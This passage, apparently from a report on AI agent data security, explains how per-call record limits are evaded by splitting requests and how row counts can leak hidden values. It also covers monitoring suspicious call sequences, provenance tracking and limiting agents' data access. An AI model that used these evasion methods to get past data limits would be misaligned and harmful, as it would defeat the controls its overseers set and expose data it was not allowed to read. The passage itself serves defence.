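Limits on quantity don't require such a list, but they are easy to get around. A limit of 100 records per call allows 5,000 records in 50 calls. A session-wide limit is better, but, like a limit on what queries reveal, it works only if the count is shared across sessions and agents. It also has to cover searches that return no records, because row counts alone can reveal a hidden value.

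Software can also look for suspicious sequences of calls. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, general rules for detecting these sequences caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless sequences. They attribute the false alarms to logs that lacked timestamps and approvals, so better records would probably help. In another study, preventing the measured leaks from a shared memory required a record of where 75% to 90% of the data came from.

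Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that limiting what an agent can infer by combining data remains a largely unsolved problem. For now, the most dependable way to reduce this risk is to give each agent access to less data. An agent that can read only the payments project can still infer things about payments, but it can't connect them with payroll or legal issues.
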